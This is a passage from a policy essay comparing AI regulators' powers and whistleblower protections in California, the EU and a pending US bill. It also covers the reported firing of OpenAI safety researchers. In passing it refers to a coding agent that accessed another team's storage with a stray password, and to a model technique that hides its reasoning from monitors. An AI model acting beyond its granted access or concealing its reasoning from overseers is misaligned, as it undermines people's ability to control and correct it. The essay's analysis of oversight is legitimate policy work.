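Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks every year, with audits due from 2028. An auditor could find that a company has ignored its own published framework. However, a company whose framework never gave anyone the authority to stop a dangerous agent could still pass the audit.

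On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, but a director or employee could still cite it when asking why their company has no auditor.

| Authority | Halt training? | Halt deployment? | Fine? | Receive reports? |
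|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No express power | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California | No express power | No express power | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | No express power | No express power | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Yes |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Not through the audit | Not through the audit | Not through the audit | A third party audits the developer each year |
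| White House accord | No | No | No | No legal duty |

The American fines are small compared with the cost of pausing. The training run in the earlier example used $200,000 worth of computing an hour, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of a five-hour pause. A fine of that size would hardly affect a developer's decision about whether to interrupt a month of training. The developer might worry more about its reputation, or about what a court case would reveal.

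There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Before ordering a halt to training, a state would need to judge whether a strange result was dangerous, and few governments employ many people who can. A mistaken order could cost millions of dollars a day. But reports are useful only if someone can act on them. If the engineer's company had to tell California about her coding agent, the state could learn of a serious weakness and still have no power to stop the agent.

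### Capture, secrecy and access

Regulators can lose their independence, or the expertise they need to use it well. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) quotes Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warning about political influence on the agency. The NRC was then planning to inspect plants much less. MacFarlane pointed to Japan, where the government and the owner of the Fukushima plant had colluded for years and the owner's "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems.

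The agency approved the changes in March 2026. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in routine inspection hours at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and others still proposed for security. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but regional teams will visit less, and the NRC will document fewer findings of very low significance. The agency says plants have performed better since 2000 and some inspections took many hours and found little. That may be right about each inspection, but small findings also help inspectors notice when a plant's standards are slipping, the kind of drift Diane Vaughan described at NASA. This drift will be harder to see if nobody writes the findings down.

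The NRC is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts, and hired only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. An inspector with every legal power she needs may still miss a problem that her predecessor would have recognised.

Embedded evaluators would face similar pressures with less protection. They would work closely with the people they assess and might hope to be hired by them, perhaps at several times their present salary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests moving evaluators between developers, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. It also suggests a waiting period before they can join a developer they have assessed. Senior American bank examiners must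 wait a year before taking paid work from some of the banks they supervised. Such rules would help, but so few people have the right skills that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave almost no evaluators.

Even an evaluator who cares only about safety, not money, could decide to soften a report to keep her access. If she publishes a damaging finding, she may not be invited back and would then be unable to look for the next danger. A plant's resident inspector doesn't face this choice, because the owner can't withdraw her access when it dislikes her findings.

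Developers have legitimate secrets. A full account of a monitoring flaw could help an attacker, and a court may force an evaluator to hand over its notes. A federal court, for instance, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. But the terms of the Hugging Face review allowed OpenAI to redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule, under which a developer could remove security details, trade secrets and other confidential material, but not findings that merely make it look bad. Evaluators could also state whether the redactions affect their conclusions, so that readers know how far to trust the rest.

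Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours to protect outside evaluators from being sued when they test models in good faith. But a safe harbour doesn't give evaluators inside access to a company. They can get that access only through a law or through a contract, which usually has an end date.

American meat inspection goes further than either. Slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. If a government applied that rule to the riskiest training runs, a developer that shut its evaluators out would have to stop those runs. Without far more qualified evaluators than exist today, the rule would also halt safe work.

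## Whistleblowing law and the risk of dismissal

Even an evaluator based at the company may never hear about the engineer's coding agent unless somebody mentions it. If the engineer tells an outsider without permission, she could lose her job. Most American law would protect her only if she reported something illegal, and the launch committee probably broke no law when it accepted the risk.

### The Right to Warn letter

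In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, because those cover illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

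VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* published the full letter. Its signatories asked developers to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body of experts. They also asked developers not to punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

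One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. The criticism is fair because readers need details to weigh a danger, but people who feel bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly be expected to provide them.

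Lawmakers had reasons to limit protection to reports of illegality. A court can decide whether a company broke a rule on storing chemicals, but it is poorly equipped to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. And if the law protected people who reported any worry, an employee who expected to be fired could report one to gain protection. The limit does less harm in older industries, where past accidents have led to rules against most of the serious dangers, but AI has few such rules. Sayidali and her co-authors give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it unclear whether American law would have protected that person.

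### What California's law covers

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or the developer's violation of the state's frontier AI law.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are also protected if they report a violation, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. It adds that the boundary of the covered group is unclear. Someone who builds the monitoring system for agents would almost certainly be covered, but an engineer who came across the agent's logs while fixing something else might not be.

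The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This clause would therefore not protect an employee who expected a model to contribute to 40 deaths, or one who thought a chatbot was harming thousands of vulnerable users one at a time.

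The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she can still be protected if she is wrong, as long as a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed it. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can sue, ask the court for a temporary order, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

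Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The California Legislature required only a good-faith belief to use it, an easier standard to meet because the belief need only be honest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response, and must share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the quarterly summaries do not go to any officer or director whom the report accuses.

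For reports that qualify, this fills two of the gaps in OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadline for safety concerns and lets Compliance close them without telling the board. But the monthly update does not have to include a decision. The company could probably comply by replying that it is still investigating, and it could repeat that reply for several months.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes, which is a serious loss because developers use contractors to test models. The same amendments exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which leaves employees fewer violations to report.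 "Illusion" still seems too strong, because a safety researcher who believes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is now protected when reporting it to the attorney general, even if the company has broken no law.

### Deadlines and publicity in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people from retaliation when they report breaches in many areas of EU law. The AI Act extended this protection to people who report infringements of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope.

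The EU whistleblowing directive covers reports of breaches of EU law. It defines a breach fairly broadly, to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. This definition might cover a developer that split one dangerous test into five harmless ones to stay below a reporting threshold, but probably not one that assessed a risk properly and accepted it.

The directive comes closer to a complete escalation path than either American law does. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and tell the reporter within another three months what it has done or plans to do. The reporter may also go straight to a public authority, which normally has the same deadlines but can take six months in justified cases.

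A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she tried her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. A missed deadline therefore lets her tell more people. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may present an imminent or obvious danger to the public. She may also do so without going to the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation, or if it is unlikely to deal with the breach, such as when it is colluding with the company. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill has a similar provision.

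The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can send it an encrypted report in any EU language. They can remain anonymous and still answer the office's questions, as OpenAI staff can through the Integrity Line. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool too, but she would find it much harder to hold an American employer to a European ban on retaliation.

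### The bill before Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect AI companies' independent contractors and current and former employees when they report to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress or certain people inside the company.

The bill before the U.S. Congress protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. A violation includes breaking federal law in connection with AI. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it also includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. This last part answers the Right to Warn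 letter, because the danger need not be illegal or kill more than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger for decades, though mainly for government employees.

Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that under the bill, a worker wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

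The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, its lead sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, when the two chambers had yet to negotiate a final version. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. They may have a better chance then, because Coons is a Democrat and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies.

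### The engineer's choices

| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Who is covered | Staff responsible for critical safety risks, and other employees if they report a violation | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
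| What they may report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation | A breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose | A security lapse, a violation of federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, a superior or a responsible colleague | Employer or authority, and the public under certain conditions | Regulators, attorney general, law enforcement, Congress or certain people at the company |
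| Belief required | Reasonable cause, or good faith for the anonymous channel | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Deadline for an answer | Monthly updates from large developers | Seven days to acknowledge, three months for feedback | None |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, temporary court order and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

Under SB 53, the engineer would have trouble describing one agent with a stray password as a threat to more than 50 lives. She would do better to report a violation. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had committed in its framework to investigating every case of unauthorised access, and the committee released the model without an investigation, she or any other employee could report that. Without that commitment, the law would probably not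 protect her if she reported to the attorney general.

The European directive has the same difficulty, and the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before release. Once the model is on sale in Europe, she could argue that the company failed in its duty to assess and reduce serious risks. She would need to show reasonable grounds for believing this. The committee's one-line minute would help her because it contains no assessment.

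The American bill would help her most. She could argue that the committee did not respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger when it read the message for fifteen minutes and blamed a careless colleague. A court might disagree, since the committee did consider the matter. The bill would work better if it defined an appropriate response as carefully as the SEC's rule for lawyers does. But she might not need that argument if the other team's storage held the model itself. The exposed password would then be a lapse that could have let somebody steal the model, and she could report it as a security vulnerability without proving any danger to the public.

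### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. OpenAI began investigating a leak after the news site The Information reported on 1 September that its Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff called in the three, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

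Korbak and Balesni had argued for months that companies should keep models' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so at least some of Korbak's conversations with Greenblatt were part of his job. Balesni said that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal on visible reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed company secrets from it.

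Each of the three heard a different reason for being fired. Korbak posted that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not the problem.

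On 8 October, the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of the leak and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They also worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

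OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, agreed with the researchers about monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

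Outsiders therefore don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policy they broke, or who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies that he was the source. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the contents of the disappearing messages to support their account. Using Signal was against company practice, though the spokeswoman said it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Two weeks later, no court had tested either account.

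*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. Whether they were fired for that is disputed, since a company can welcome auditors and still limit what each employee may tell them. But staff need to know those limits before they speak, and Korbak has asked for rules that state them. Employees who saw OpenAI's contact for METR lose his job over how he talked to METR will probably now say less to any auditor, even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissal that it can't disclose.

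SB 53 might protect part of what the three did. Safety researchers are likely to be covered employees, and their warnings to superiors about models that nobody can monitor could be protected if they reasonably believed the danger was specific and catastrophic. Their conversations with Greenblatt would not be protected, because he is not a listed recipient.

In another disputed dismissal, in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called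 the accusation "absolutely false". The public has seen neither the complaint nor the evidence, so it can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, used an accusation as a pretext, or did some of both.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

The employer holds most of the evidence and nearly always has another reason to offer for the dismissal. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving any reason, provided the real one isn't illegal. A company can also find a reason by investigating the employee, because people who use their phones for work will often have broken some rule about messaging, and the company decides which breaches to pursue.

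The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation when many employees raise concerns, and OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day. If 80% of its safety researchers had raised a serious concern that summer, the chance that three picked at random would all have done so is 0.8³, or about 51%. If only 10% had, the chance is one in a thousand. Outsiders don't know the true share, so a comparison with colleagues would be more useful. If a hundred other employees used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it dismissed these people.

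The facts are often unclear, so many cases depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a court is sure that the engineer's report played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway for sharing a log. If she must prove that she would not have been fired without the report, she loses, because the court puts the chance of that at only 40%.

SB 53 is more favourable to her. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, and the company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't put a number on this standard, but if it means roughly 75%, the company's 60% isn't enough and she wins. The federal bill would reach the same result by using an existing procedure for airline workers, which Modern Action lists as 49 U.S.C. 42121(b). The European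 directive goes further. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that the American version of this rule spares whistleblowers from having to prove that their employer meant to retaliate. They need only show that their complaint contributed to the dismissal. The case was brought by Trevor Murray, an analyst whom the Swiss bank UBS dismissed in 2012 after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research. In 2025 an appeals court again threw out the jury verdict in his favor, over the wording of the judge's instructions, so he still had no final victory thirteen years after losing his job. A temporary order that keeps a whistleblower employed, or at least paid, may help her more than a better chance of eventually winning.

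Favourable rules of proof are also useless to people the law doesn't cover. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) studied the first three years of whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the contributing-factor rule. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge. Moberly found that officials rejected many cases because the employee or the complaint fell outside the Act, before anyone weighed the employer's reasons. Some of the other cases may have settled, and some complaints were surely weak. SB 53's narrow definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk could have the same effect as the limits of Sarbanes-Oxley.

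### Secrecy and cleared recipients

Developers have good reasons to worry about what their staff tell outsiders. A description of how a model is built could save a competitor months of work, and the full record of testing a model on biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. Spying is also a real possibility. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a Saudi national was arrested weeks before the dismissals for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

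The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report their measures against insider threats and to notify it of acute security risks within 72 hours. This is sensible protection against theft, but a security team with a 72-hour deadline may not check whether an employee's unexplained contact with an outsider was a leak or a protected warning. A law of this kind should require that check.

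The evidence suggests that legal protection would encourage few staff to skip the internal channel, another outcome developers might fear. In 2017, the SEC reported that almost 83% of the insiders who had received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally, or knew that their supervisors or compliance staff were already aware of it. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies and found that 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem at work. Both groups include only people who eventually reported outside their organisation, so they leave out everyone whose employer solved the problem. Callers to the British advice line behaved similarly.

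Badly written laws can discourage employees from reporting concerns internally. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC, so it didn't cover employees who had told only their managers. SB 53 and the federal bill avoid this mistake by protecting internal reports as well.

When a concern does leave the company, protecting secrets depends mostly on who receives it. American intelligence officers have had a route for classified complaints since 1998. An officer takes an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees, whose members are allowed to see classified information. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the officer may go to the committees directly, after getting instructions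 on how to do so securely.

The route nearly failed in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine past the seven-day deadline. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it about two weeks later. The deadline allowed the inspector general to see the delay and object, although it didn't force the director to comply.

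A government AI institute could receive reports from developers' staff in the same way, with cleared experts, secure storage and fixed deadlines. The experts would need to see whatever the concern was about. Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks. METR therefore couldn't fully check a concern like Balesni's, that a new design would hide a model's reasoning.

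Congress would also have to amend American trade secrets law. Since 2016, it has given people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The Right to Warn letter criticized this limit. Extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers would protect the engineer without letting her publish anything.

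Cleared recipients may be slow or become too close to the companies, and the public can't see what they do with a report. The European rule on going public is a useful backstop. For hazardous information, however, it should allow whistleblowers to describe only the danger and the officials' failure to act, without the technical details, which most reports won't need.
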